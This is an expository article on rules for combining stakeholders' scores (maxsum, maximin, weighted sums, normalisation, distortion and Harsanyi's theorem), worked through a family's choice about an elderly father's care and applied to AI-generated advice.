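# Rules for combining stakeholders' scores of options, and their use in AI-generated advice

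## Stakeholders, options and scores

An aggregation rule is a procedure for turning several people's evaluations of a set of options into a single choice, a ranking or a short list. A hiring committee uses one when it adds up its members' marks for each candidate, and so does a website that suggests a restaurant to friends who like different food. When someone asks an AI system for advice about a decision that affects other people, those people can score the options or the system can estimate their scores. Either way, the system needs a rule for combining the scores into a recommendation. Different reasonable rules can produce different recommendations from the same scores.

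Social choice theory is the study of such procedures. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* describes it as a cluster of models and results about how individual inputs (votes, preferences, judgments, measures of welfare) become collective outputs. In his Nobel lecture, *The Possibility of Social Choice*, the economist Amartya Sen (1999) described the field's central question as how anyone can reach "cogent aggregative judgments about the society" when its members differ in their preferences, concerns and predicaments. This question arises even in a family of three.

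### A family decision

A woman asks an AI adviser what to do about her ageing father, who needs more care than he now gets. She (the user), her father and her brother are the stakeholders, meaning the people whose interests the decision affects and whose scores count. Each stakeholder scores the same four options from 0 (worst) to 10 (best).

| Option | User | Father | Brother |
|---|---|---|---|
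| A: the father moves in with her | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| B: a paid carer visits him at home | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| C: a residential home | 10 | 1 | 4 |
| D: he moves in with the brother | 3 | 4 | 9 |

A score table has a row for each option and a column for each stakeholder. An aggregation rule takes the table and returns an option, a ranking or a set of options.

Some comparisons need hardly any rule. Suppose the adviser had also found a second care agency, with less reliable staff, and the three had scored it (4, 6, 5). The carer in option B is better for the user and the father and no worse for the brother, so nobody has a reason to prefer the second agency. An option is Pareto-dominated when another option is at least as good for every stakeholder and better for at least one. Endriss (2010) points out in *Lecture Notes on Fair Division* that this test doesn't involve comparing one person's scores with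 another's and doesn't depend on how strongly anyone feels. The test is also weak, because it can fail to rule out an option that gives one person everything.

None of the four options in the table is Pareto-dominated. A, C and D are each somebody's favourite. B is nobody's favourite, but moving from B to A lowers the brother's score by three points, moving to C lowers the father's by six and the brother's by one, and moving to D lowers the user's by two and the father's by three. Any choice among the four therefore gives at least one person a lower score than another option would have, so whoever chooses has to decide whose loss to accept.

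### Four rules, four answers

Write $s_i(a)$ for the score that stakeholder $i$ gives to option $a$. The *weighted sum* multiplies each stakeholder's score by a fixed weight $w_i$, adds the results and picks the option with the largest total:

$$\arg\max_a \sum_i w_i\, s_i(a)$$

*Maxsum* is the same rule with equal weights, so that only the plain total counts:

$$\arg\max_a \sum_i s_i(a)$$

*Maximin* looks up the lowest score in each row and picks the option whose lowest score is highest:

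$$\arg\max_a \min_i s_i(a)$$

The *maximum-score rule* looks up the highest score in each row instead, and picks the option that holds the highest single score from anyone:

$$\arg\max_a \max_i s_i(a)$$

The rules give these figures for the family's table. The weighted sum uses weights of 1/4 for the user, 1/4 for the father and 1/2 for the brother. The winner under each rule is in bold.

| Option | Plain sum | Lowest score | Highest score | Weighted sum |
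|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: moves in with her | **18** | 2 | 8 | 5.00 |
| B: paid carer | 17 | **5** | 7 | 5.50 |
| C: residential home | 15 | 1 | **10** | 4.75 |
| D: moves in with brother | 16 | 3 | 9 | **6.25** |

Each option wins under one of the rules. The scores are the same every time, so the different results come entirely from how each rule combines the scores in a row. Under maxsum, the high scores from the user and the father make up for the brother's 2, while under maximin nothing can make up for it. The maximum-score rule uses only the highest score in each row. The weighted sum gives D only because somebody decided that the brother should count double. There may be a good reason for that (perhaps he has done most of the caring so far), but it has to come from outside the table.

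Rules can also return ties, and a dominated option can be among the tied winners. A second residential home with scores (10, 1, 3) would tie with C under the maximum-score rule, although C is better for the brother and equal for the other two. Endriss notes this defect, and also that at least one of the tied winners is always undominated.

The names of these rules differ from field to field. Economists and philosophers call maxsum "utilitarian" and maximin "egalitarian", and Endriss calls the maximum-score rule "elitist". In group recommendation, the branch of computer science that picks films or restaurants for several people at once, *Consensus vs. Dissent* (Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile, 2026) calls the three rules Additive Utilitarian, Least Misery and Most Pleasure. Voting theorists call adding scores "range voting", which *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) defines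 as a rule where each voter gives each candidate a score between 0 and 1 and the candidate with the largest sum wins.

| Rule | Other names |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum | weighted average, simple additive weighting |
| Maxsum | utilitarian, additive, Additive Utilitarian, range voting |
| Maximin | egalitarian, Least Misery |
| Maximum-score rule | maximax, elitist, Most Pleasure |

The names in the left-hand column describe only the arithmetic, whereas the older names can mislead. "Utilitarian" implies a moral doctrine that a committee adding up scores may not hold. "Egalitarian" suggests a preference for equal scores, but maximin ranks (6, 10, 10) above (5, 5, 5).

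### Where advice needs a rule

An AI adviser that takes the whole family into account must identify the stakeholders, generate options, obtain scores, combine the scores and present the result. The rule applies when the scores are combined, but the earlier steps can determine the result before then.

*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) starts from a "stakeholder population" of everyone an AI system will affect. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) likewise counts all affected actors as stakeholders, including the general public, and not only those with money at stake. Considering all of them is harder for a chatbot in a private conversation, because it gets input from only one. In *I Talked to an AI Chatbot, So What's Next?* (2026), a study of how young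 adults in the United States use chatbots to cope with emotions, the chatbot typically had only the user's account of an interpersonal conflict and could reinforce it. A model may also move closer to the user's perspective during a conversation. In the experiment behind *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), people discussed a charitable donation with an adviser, and the language model came to resemble its advisees by accommodating their perspective.

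In the family's table, the choice of option depends on whose scores are included. Maxsum and maximin disagree on the full table, but without the brother's scores both pick A, which has a total of 16 and a lowest score of 8. If the father's scores are also left out, all the rules pick C, the residential home, which he scores at 1. An adviser that considers only the user's scores has nothing to aggregate, so it doesn't need to choose between rules, but it leaves out everyone else who might object.

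Leaving out an option can also change the result. If the adviser never thinks of the paid carer, maximin picks D, in which the father goes to live with the brother and the lowest score is 3. A language model has far too many possible answers to list, so a person or system always draws up a shortlist first. Conitzer and colleagues observe that in most training methods based on human feedback, people choose among a small, explicit set of responses.

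Stakeholders can score the options themselves, or a model can estimate their scores. Estimation is tempting when a stakeholder is absent or cannot answer. Conitzer and colleagues mention that small children and animals might need dedicated representatives, and a father with advanced dementia could be in a similar position. One way to estimate scores is to use a simulated stakeholder, a language model prompted to judge the options from one person's point of view.

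*AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (2026) describes a complete procedure of this sort. One model plays ten stakeholder personas in a simulated workshop. The panel agrees on criteria and scores each pathway (a possible course of action) on each of them. Each persona then proposes its own non-negative weights for the criteria, which must sum to one. A persona's total for a pathway is the sum of the agreed scores, each multiplied by that persona's weight for the criterion. The ranking orders the pathways by their average total across the ten personas.

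The criterion weights express what each persona cares about, but they do not make any persona count for more than another. The rule that combines the stakeholders is maxsum, because an average over ten personas is the sum divided by ten. The personas also share one set of agreed scores, so they can disagree only in their criterion weights. Weights on people are separate, and *Predicting Group Choices from Group Profiles* (2023) describes them as a remedy for the way additive rules treat all members of a group as equally important.

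The last step, presentation, need not produce a single recommendation. In *KITA AI*, Mayoral-Macau, Lai and colleagues (2026) complain that decision-support systems still tend to deliver a single consensus outcome. In their system for policy questions, language-model agents with different stakeholder personas deliberate, and the policymaker receives a preferred proposal along with the reasoning and numerical indicators behind each position. An adviser could also present an advice set, a short list of options, but would then need a way to choose which options to include. Or it could show the user the whole table and let her decide, in which case she combines the scores herself.

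### Rankings and opinions about facts

The rules above need scores, but many voting systems require less information. In most elections with ranked ballots, voters put the candidates in order without saying how much they prefer one to another. Endriss points out that a person may know that she likes chocolate better than strawberries and strawberries better than potatoes without being able to say how much better. *Lark* (2025), which describes a system of language-model agents serving several stakeholders, uses rankings instead of scores for this reason, and to avoid comparing one stakeholder's numbers with another's. It uses a weighted Borda count, in which each stakeholder ranks the options and each place in the ranking earns a fixed number of points.

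With four options, first place earns three points, second place two, third place one and last place none. If the three family members count equally, A and B tie on five points, and C and D tie on four. These points don't reflect the size of the gaps between scores. The father's scores fall by one from A to B and by three from B to D, but each drop is a single step in his ranking.

Pairwise majority voting does worse on this family. The user and the father prefer A to B, the father and the brother prefer B to C, and the user and the brother prefer C to A. Each of these three options therefore loses to another by two votes to one, a pattern known as Condorcet's paradox. D doesn't resolve it, because D loses to both A and B. Maxsum can use the scores to separate A, B and C, but this assumes that a 5 from the brother and a 5 from his sister are comparable.

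Scores of this kind also differ from opinions about a fact, even when the same people give both as numbers. Suppose the adviser asks all three how likely the father is to have a serious fall within a year if he stays at home. They are then estimating the same thing, and they can be wrong about it. *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) treats combining such opinions as a problem in its own right, and its examples include a panel of climate experts and a jury. The classic result is Condorcet's jury theorem, which applies to yes-or-no questions. If jurors judge independently and each is right more often than chance, the majority is right more often than any one of them, and its chance of being right approaches 100% as the jury grows. Three independent jurors who are each right 70% of the time produce a correct majority about 78% of the time.

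*Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators* (Conitzer, 2012) extends this idea to elections. If there is a correct outcome and each vote is a noisy perception of it, a model of the noise determines which outcome is most likely to be correct, and choosing that outcome is a voting rule. *Objective Social Choice* (2020) calls this approach "objective", in contrast to the "subjective" approach, which starts from people's own preferences.

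The scores for the father's care are mainly subjective. The brother's 2 for option A and the user's 8 can both be right, and asking more relatives would not bring them together. It can be sensible to discount an estimate of the risk of a fall that is far from all the others, because it may be an error, whereas a lone low score for an option may come from the person who would bear the burden.

In practice, questions of fact and questions of interest mix. The father may score the residential home at 1 because he wrongly believes that his daughter would stop visiting, in which case the adviser should correct the belief before combining any scores. If he cannot give a score and a model estimates it, the estimate is a factual claim about him. Averaging five such estimates is a reasonable way to reduce noise, but averaging his score with his son's means deciding whose interests to put first.

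### Rules that nobody states

An AI adviser that skips the table, reads the user's message and replies that a paid carer would be best is still using an aggregation rule. Social choice theorists define a rule as a mapping from individual inputs to a collective output, and different sets of instructions can produce the same mapping (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). An adviser that returns one option for each family it hears about has such a mapping, even if no one wrote it down. (If its answers vary from one attempt to the next, the mapping includes some chance.) *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (Du, 2026) makes this point for cases where maxsum and maximin recommend different options. A model that gives a single recommendation in such a case, without a specified rule, has thereby also settled how to combine the preferences.

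A single answer reveals little about which rule produced it. A reply of "A" fits maxsum, but it also fits an adviser that sides with the father, who narrowly prefers A. Researchers therefore have to compare a model's choices with each rule's over many tables of scores. In *Consistent Explainers or Unreliable Narrators?* (2025), the choices of three of four models came closest to the additive rule, and the fourth's to Most Pleasure. Du cautions that agreement with a rule's output does not show that the model followed the rule internally.

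Some of the combining happens during training, before the user types anything. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, observe that training meant to align language models with human preferences often merges differing judgments into one preferred response or one reward signal. In the standard method, people compare pairs of responses, and developers fit a reward model, a network that assigns each response a number, to predict those comparisons. Conitzer and colleagues point out that this method assumes everyone's choices reflect one true reward function, apart from noise. When these people want different things, the method treats a conflict of interests as a disagreement about a fact. Conitzer and colleagues call the result a "rather intransparent or flawed" form of preference aggregation.

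## Putting scores on a common scale

Giving stakeholders equal weights means little unless their scores share a unit. In the care example, maxsum picks option A, in which the father moves in with his daughter. That result depends on a point from the brother counting as much as a point from anyone else. Suppose he had scored the options out of 20 rather than 10, and the adviser hadn't noticed. His scores would be 4, 10, 8 and 18, the totals for A to D would be 20, 22, 19 and 25, and maxsum would pick option D, in which the father moves in with the brother. The brother's opinions are the same as before, but the effect is the same as doubling his weight. The weighted sum that picked D earlier counted him double, and its four figures are these totals divided by four.

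### What each rule needs the numbers to mean

Social choice theorists specify what scores mean by asking which rescalings would preserve all the information in them. For example, multiplying everyone's scores by ten may only change the unit of measurement, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares to switching from centimetres to inches. A rule that uses only the preserved information must make the same choice before and after such a rescaling.

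Scores can allow several kinds of comparison between people. A level comparison is between how well off two people are, such as "the father is better off under B than the brother is under A". A difference comparison is between one person's gain and another's loss. For example, the user might lose three points and the brother gain three in going from A to B. A zero comparison places someone above or below a line with a fixed meaning, such as the point where life is neither good nor bad.

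| Rule | Rescalings that never change the choice | What people's scores must share |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto test | $s_i \to \phi_i(s_i)$, with any increasing function for each person | nothing |
| Maxsum, weighted sum | $s_i \to a\,s_i + b_i$, with one $a>0$ for everyone and any $b_i$ | comparable differences |
| Maximin, maximum-score rule | $s_i \to \phi(s_i)$, with one increasing function for everyone | comparable levels |
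| Product of scores | $s_i \to a_i\,s_i$, with any $a_i>0$ for each person | a meaningful zero |

The family's scores show how these requirements differ. If the brother marks more harshly and gives every option three points less, maxsum still picks A, by 15 to 14, because every total falls by the same amount. Maximin switches from B to D because his score for B, the paid carer, is now 2, while the lowest score for D is still the user's 3. Replacing every score in the table with its square root instead changes maxsum's choice from A (7.07) to B (7.12), because square roots shrink gaps between high scores more than gaps between low ones. Maximin and the maximum-score rule keep their choices because the order of all twelve scores is unchanged.

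A change of unit can also have opposite effects under different rules. The brother's favourite, D, wins under maxsum if his scores are doubled, and under maximin if they are halved.

B has the higher product of scores, 175 against 128 for A. Doubling the brother's scores doubles both products, so B stays ahead. Adding two points to each of his scores puts A ahead, 256 to 245, so the choice depends on where zero falls on his scale. *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness* (2026) likewise finds that, in games where each player pursues their own payoff, rescaling one player's payoffs changes the measured inefficiency when payoffs are added but not when they are multiplied.

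Choosing a zero is partly an ethical matter. Endriss suggests that when people start from very different positions, it may make more sense to count their gains and losses than their absolute levels. Using changes instead of levels doesn't affect which option maxsum selects, but it makes maximin protect whoever loses most, who may have started out comfortable, instead of whoever ends up worst off.

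### Comparing one person with another

For much of the twentieth century, most economists thought that comparing different people's satisfaction had no empirical meaning. List (2002), in *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?*, quotes Lionel Robbins's 1932 verdict: "There is no way of comparing the satisfactions of two different people." People can't observe each other's minds, and behaviour isn't enough to determine whose satisfaction is greater.

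A person's choices reveal a good deal about their own scale. Suppose the father is indifferent between the paid carer (B) for certain and a gamble with a 6/7 chance of A and a 1/7 chance of the residential home (C). For him, B then lies six-sevenths of the way from C to A, which matches his scores of 1 for C, 7 for B and 8 for A. Economists call numbers inferred from such gambles von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities. But scores of 10, 70 and 80 would describe the same choices, and his choices between gambles don't reveal how large his daughter's unit is.

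John Harsanyi replied in 1955 that people compare different people's satisfactions all the time, by imagining themselves in someone else's place with that person's tastes. He thought it unwarranted to assume, without evidence, that two people who behave alike feel differently. He also argued that if individuals and society all satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and society respects unanimous preferences, society must rank options by a weighted sum of individual utilities. As *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* points out, his theorem doesn't identify the weights, so it supports adding utilities but doesn't provide a common unit for them.

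List accepts Robbins's point about evidence but rejects his conclusion. Different ways of assigning utilities to people can fit all the observations equally well. W. V. Quine argued that the same is true of translations of a language, yet people still translate. They can also compare utilities if they agree to treat certain states as equally significant for everyone, or to infer utility from some observable sign. The family might agree that a score of 0 means "I could not live with this". Such an agreement is partly a moral decision. Robbins didn't think the dispute mattered much for policy, and he called its practical implications "very slender" in *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, a comment on his critic Roy Harrod.

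*Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability* (Sen, 1970) examines the cases between full comparability and none. Few people doubt that the Romans lost more than Nero gained when Rome burned, even if they can't say how much more. In the family's case, suppose one of the brother's points is worth $\lambda$ of the others' points, with $\lambda$ unknown. The totals are $16+2\lambda$ for A, $12+5\lambda$ for B, $11+4\lambda$ for C and $7+9\lambda$ for D. B beats C at every positive $\lambda$, so maxsum rules out C, the residential home, whatever the brother's unit. A has the highest total when $\lambda$ is below 9/7, or about 1.29, and D has the highest when it is above. An adviser who is confident that $\lambda$ is within a quarter of 1 can therefore recommend A, but one who thinks it might be as high as 2 can only narrow the choice to A and D.

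### Normalising the scores

Normalisation imposes a common scale by arithmetic, giving some statistical feature of each person's scores the same size for everyone. Range normalisation sets each person's worst option to 0 and best to 1:

$$r_i(a)=\frac{s_i(a)-\min_b s_i(b)}{\max_b s_i(b)-\min_b s_i(b)}$$

Variance normalisation subtracts each person's mean score $\mu_i$ and divides by the standard deviation $\sigma_i$, the usual measure of spread:

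$$z_i(a)=\frac{s_i(a)-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

Unit-sum normalisation divides each score by that person's total, so that everyone has one unit to spread over the options. It requires non-negative scores and a meaningful zero:

$$u_i(a)=\frac{s_i(a)}{\sum_b s_i(b)}$$

Adding range-normalised utilities is known as relative utilitarianism, after Dhillon and Mertens (1999). Their paper, *Relative Utilitarianism*, derived the rule from weakened versions of Kenneth Arrow's axioms for social choice. *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (2019) notes that, in practice, normalising also stops one person from outweighing the rest by reporting enormous numbers.

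The fairness of equal ranges is disputed. *Fair Utilitarianism* notes that critics have attacked 0–1 scaling almost as often as authors have used it. One objection, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to Daniel Hausman, concerns expensive tastes: the scaling treats someone content with cheap food as no better off than someone satisfied only by caviar. In the care example, a brother mildly inconvenienced by his worst option would count as much as a father who dreads his.

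Range normalisation also ignores how scores are spread between the extremes. Suppose one stakeholder scores four options 0, 0, 10 and 10, and another scores them 0, 5, 5 and 10. Both have the same range, but the average gap between two options is 6.7 points for the first stakeholder and 5 for the second, so the first has more influence over most choices. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* makes the same objection using moral theories instead of people. Under range normalisation, someone 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism with upper and lower limits on value, and 1% confident in an absolute ban on lying, would have to refuse to lie to a murderer at the door. The paper tentatively prefers variance normalisation as the best way to give each party "equal say".

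In 1970, Sen proposed a form of unit-sum scaling that first sets each person's worst option to 0. He did so to show that the 0–1 method had no special claim to fairness. The weakness of unit-sum scaling is that a person who likes many options must split the total among them, so each gets only a small score, while a person who likes one option can give it the whole total.

The other rules work badly after range normalisation. Each stakeholder now gives their favourite a score of 1, so A, C and D tie under the maximum-score rule, as the favourites would in any other table. Any option that is somebody's worst has a minimum of 0. Maximin still picks B for this family, with a minimum of 2/7, only because B is nobody's worst. If a fourth relative ranked B last, all four options would tie at 0 under maximin.

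### Options nobody wants

Each person's original scores span seven points, so range normalisation leaves maxsum's choice at A. Suppose we add an option E, in which the father carries on alone without extra help, with scores of (0, 0, 5). Nobody would pick E, because B and D both Pareto-dominate it, but it widens the user's range to ten points and the father's to eight, while the brother's stays at seven. Each of the brother's points then counts for more than one of the user's or the father's, which puts B ahead of A, with normalised totals of 1.804 and 1.800. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) credits Arrow with noticing this sensitivity to dominated options in 1951.

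The other normalisations have a similar problem. The last column of this table shows the results when the list includes two versions of A, perhaps with the father in different bedrooms, and each person scores both versions the same.

| Scores that maxsum adds | Winner among A–D | Winner with E added | Winner with A listed twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | A | A | A |
| Range-normalised | A | B | A |
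| Variance-normalised | A | D | A |
| Unit-sum | A | A | D |

E has an even stronger effect under variance normalisation, because it widens the spread of the user's and father's scores and narrows the brother's. Under unit-sum scaling, the second copy of A takes much of the user's and father's fixed total but little of the brother's. An adviser that generates its own options can therefore change the recommendation by including a hopeless or redundant option.

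Normalising scores within each decision can make the choices circular. When there are only two options, range normalisation gives each person's preferred option 1 and the other 0, so maxsum becomes a majority vote. Pairwise choices among A, B and C are then subject to Condorcet's paradox again.

The alternative is to normalise over every option that could conceivably arise. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* defends using information about unavailable options with an example from David Pearce. Under one plan, four kindergarten children get 1,001 toys each and a fifth dies of an illness; under the other, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured. If each child's scores are scaled to these two plans alone, one extra toy counts as much as a life. Adding possible outcomes in which each of the other children dies makes the toy count for much less. However, the choice then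 depends on preferences about options not on offer, and someone has to decide which of these to include. An adviser can approximate this method by asking everyone to score against the same described extremes instead of the best and worst options in the table, though people may still interpret the descriptions differently.

### When only rankings are available

An adviser could avoid the problem of units by asking for rankings, as the *Lark* system does. Distortion is a measure of how much the missing gaps between scores can cost. It compares the highest total any option could have had with the total of the option chosen, in the worst case over all scores that fit the rankings:

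$$\text{distortion}=\max_{\text{scores fitting the rankings}}\ \frac{\text{highest total of any option}}{\text{total of the chosen option}}$$

*Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) explains that a rule with a distortion of $\alpha$ guarantees at least $1/\alpha$ of the best possible total score. If scores have no limit, one person's preference could outweigh everyone else's by any amount, and a rule that always picks a definite winner guarantees nothing. Most researchers therefore assume that each person's scores add up to 1 ("unit-sum" scores), which amounts to assuming a common scale.

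*Computational Aspects of Distortion* (Ebadian, Latifian et al., 2026) proves that there is always a worst case in which each person splits their unit equally among their top few options and gives the rest nothing. In the family's case, the user might value only C, the father might value all four options equally, and the brother might value D, B and C equally. C's total would then be 19/12 and A's would be 1/4, so choosing A could forfeit more than five-sixths of the best total. Choosing B could be even worse, because nobody ranks it first and its total could be zero. Rankings alone therefore can't distinguish a good compromise from an option that no one values.

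Positional rules, such as the Borda count, award each option points for its place in each stakeholder's ranking. For four options, the best deterministic positional rule that Ebadian and colleagues found has a distortion of 8.333, which guarantees only 12% of the best total. Choosing an option at random, with probabilities proportional to the options' points, lowers the distortion to 2.188, a guarantee of about 46%. No randomised rule can get below 2.092. But these guarantees hold only on average over the draws, and a family would draw once. With the points that achieve 2.188, the father would have about a 27% chance of going into the residential home.

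The guarantees weaken as the number of options grows. *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik, 2026) reports that, under unit-sum scores, the best possible distortion for $m$ options grows in proportion to $m^2$ for deterministic rules and $\sqrt{m}$ for randomised ones. These bounds are of little use for language models, which have too many possible replies to list. Ge and colleagues instead describe each reply by $d$ features and assume that a person's score is a weighted sum of them. If the rule has access to the features, the best possible distortion for randomised rules grows with $\sqrt{d}$, regardless of the number of replies.

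## Adding the scores, with and without weights

Once the scores share a unit, the result of a weighted sum depends on the weights. Maxsum weights all stakeholders equally. Only the ratios between the weights matter, because doubling every weight doubles every option's total and leaves their order unchanged. If every weight is positive, the rule never picks a Pareto-dominated option.

A ratio of weights is an exchange rate between one person's points and another's. In the care example, choosing D over A (the father moves in with the brother instead of the user) costs the user five points and the father four, and gains the brother seven. D therefore beats A when

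$$7\,w_{\text{brother}} > 5\,w_{\text{user}} + 4\,w_{\text{father}}$$

With equal weights it doesn't, because 7 is less than 9. A point also counts the same at every level, so raising the brother's score from 2 to 3 counts as much as raising it from 8 to 9.

The next table shows the totals as the brother's share of the weight rises, with the user and the father splitting the rest equally.

| Brother's share | A | B | C | D |
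|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | **8.00** | 6.00 | 5.50 | 3.50 |
| 20% | **6.80** | 5.80 | 5.20 | 4.60 |
| 33.3% (maxsum) | **6.00** | 5.67 | 5.00 | 5.33 |
| 40% | 5.60 | 5.60 | 4.90 | **5.70** |
| 50% | 5.00 | 5.50 | 4.75 | **6.25** |
| 100% | 2.00 | 5.00 | 4.00 | **9.00** |

The winner changes from A to D when his share passes 9/23, or about 39%. B, the paid carer, is within 0.05 points of the lead at that point but never leads. B can win only if the father's weight is greater than the user's. If the father's weight is twice the user's, for example, B wins when the brother's weight is between 1.67 and 2 times the user's.

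### What a weight can stand for

People's scores can be weighted unequally for several respectable reasons, which lead to different weights. The facts and weights below are invented, but a family could plausibly argue for any of the weights.

| Reason | Supposed facts | Weights (user, father, brother) | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| People represented | The brother also answers for his wife and two children | 1, 1, 4 | D |
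| Size of the stake | The father's daily life changes most | 1, 3, 1 | A |
| Entitlement | The user will pay for whatever they choose | 3, 1, 1 | C |
| Expertise | The brother is a nurse | 1, 1, 2 | D |
| Vulnerability | The father is frail and the brother is ill | 1, 4, 3 | B |

Weights are easiest to defend when they count people. Giving the brother a weight of 4 has the same effect as putting four identical columns in the score table, which represents his family accurately if his wife and children would give the same scores as he does.

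Weighting someone's scores by their stake can count that stake twice. If the family's scores are already comparable, the seven points between the father's best and worst options reflect his large stake, so tripling his weight exaggerates it. The weight makes more sense after range normalisation, which removes the information about who has more to lose.

Expertise is a poor reason to give someone's interests more weight. A nurse's estimate of the father's risk of falling deserves extra weight, but the nurse's training doesn't make it worse for him to lose his own spare room. Entitlement, by contrast, can give someone a larger say even when the decision hardly affects them.

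A weight for vulnerability applies to a person's score under every option, including those that suit them well. The father's score would count four times as much as the user's even if the options gave him an 8 and a 7. Some rules instead give the largest weight to whoever has the lowest score under each option, so the person they protect can change from one option to the next.

Designers of AI systems also have to choose weights. The simulated expert panel described earlier weights its personas equally. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Foale and colleagues, 2024) discusses systems that learn from a separate reward signal for each stakeholder. A developer can fix the trade-off between the signals before training, but Vamplew and colleagues warn that this may reproduce the population's average preferences and neglect minorities. Alternatively, the system can learn many policies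 (ways of behaving), each suited to a different trade-off, and the stakeholders can choose one by consultation or vote. This takes time, and if they vote, they again need a rule for combining the votes.

Sahoo and Chhawacharia (2025), in *The Last Vote*, propose an Incident Severity Score for harm that language models do to democratic institutions. The score would weight and combine evaluations from different stakeholder groups, and safety committees with members from those groups would carry out the assessments. They concede that the weighting assumes rational behaviour and may overlook unequal power and strategic manipulation. They leave testing the score on documented failures to future work.

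### Harsanyi's theorem

None of this explains why anyone should add scores in the first place. The best-known argument is Harsanyi's aggregation theorem of 1955. It concerns lotteries, meaning choices that lead to different outcomes with known probabilities. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, sets out three premises:

1. Each individual's ranking of lotteries satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory, so that numbers exist for the outcomes whose probability-weighted average matches the ranking.
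2. The overall ranking, which says which lotteries are better all things considered, satisfies the same axioms.
3. If one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for someone, it is better overall. (Economists call this the ex ante Pareto principle, because it applies before anyone knows how the lottery turns out.)

It follows that a weighted sum of individual utilities, with positive weights, represents the overall value of an outcome:

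$$V(x)=\sum_i w_i\,u_i(x)$$

*Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) gives a proof that needs little mathematics. Ann likes apples, Bob likes strawberries, and both like coconuts least. The proof sets the value of a coconut at zero for each of them, and the overall value at zero when both get a coconut. It then compares two coin tosses. In the first, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry, and tails gives each a coconut. In the second, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob a strawberry.

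Ann has a 50% chance of an apple either way, and Bob has a 50% chance of a strawberry either way. By the third premise, the two tosses are equally good overall. By the second, the value of each toss is the average of its two outcomes, so

$$\tfrac12 V(\text{apple},\text{strawberry})=\tfrac12 V(\text{apple},\text{coconut})+\tfrac12 V(\text{coconut},\text{strawberry})$$

The value of the pair is therefore the sum of two separate values. If Bob gets a coconut whatever happens, only Ann's interests are at stake, so the overall ranking must match hers. $V(\text{apple},\text{coconut})$ is then her utility for an apple multiplied by a constant. The same reasoning applies to Bob, and the two constants are the weights.

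An egalitarian should object to the comparison of the coin tosses. The first toss always leaves Ann and Bob equally well off, while the second always leaves one better off than the other. Anyone who values equality for its own sake may prefer the first, but the third premise rules this out because neither Ann nor Bob has a reason to prefer either toss. Greaves notes that this is a principled ground for rejecting the premise.

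A post on an online forum, *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, applies the theorem to an AI that acts for a population. (CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is a proposal that an AI should do what people would want on reflection.) The post argues that an AI that satisfies the expected utility axioms but doesn't maximise a weighted sum may choose an option that is worse for everyone. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) proves that if the Pareto principle is violated only slightly, the result is still close to a weighted sum.

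### Where the weights come from

In the proof, Ann's weight is the overall value of giving her her favourite fruit while Bob gets a coconut, on a scale where 1 means that both get their favourite. Someone has to judge that value before the theorem can be applied. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) adds that no version of the theorem could guarantee equal weights unless it gave meaning to the scales of the individual utilities.

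Gustafsson and Kowalczyk obtain equal weights by adding a principle of impartiality, which holds that two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. Let Ann and Bob swap levels $p$ and $q$. With each weight multiplied into that person's utilities, the total must stay the same:

$$u_{\text{Ann}}(p)+u_{\text{Bob}}(q)=u_{\text{Ann}}(q)+u_{\text{Bob}}(p)$$

This can hold for all levels only if their utility functions differ by a constant, which doesn't affect any comparison. The argument is sound, but it assumes that Ann's level of well-being can be compared with Bob's, so someone who doubts this can't use it.

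Harsanyi also argued for equal weights by imagining someone who judges society with an equal chance of being in anyone's place. In a passage quoted in *Harsanyi's simple “proof” of utilitarianism*, he concluded that such a person, if rational, would rank outcomes by the average of everyone's utilities, which count equally because the chances are equal. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* starts from Harsanyi's theorem and derives equal weights on range-normalised utilities by adding anonymity and limits on which preferences may affect the result.

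Each stakeholder's weight must stay the same from one option to the next. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) states this for machine learning, where the same weights apply whatever situation the system is in. A commenter on the CEV post shows what goes wrong otherwise. Alice values a cure for prostate cancer at 10 and one for breast cancer at 15, and Bob values them at 100 and 150. Suppose Alice's opinion counts double on breast cancer and Bob's counts double on prostate cancer, because these diseases mostly affect women and men respectively. The prostate cancer cure then wins by 210 to 180, although both of them prefer the breast cancer cure. An adviser that gives extra weight to whoever "knows most" about each option can make this mistake.

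### Are the numbers welfare?

Sen accepted Harsanyi's mathematics but denied that it established utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome has the largest sum of well-being. The theorem adds up von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, which describe how people rank gambles. Sen complained that a companion theorem contained "no independent concept of individual utilities" for social welfare to be the sum of (quoted in Fleurbaey and Mongin, 2015, *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*). His complaint applies equally here.

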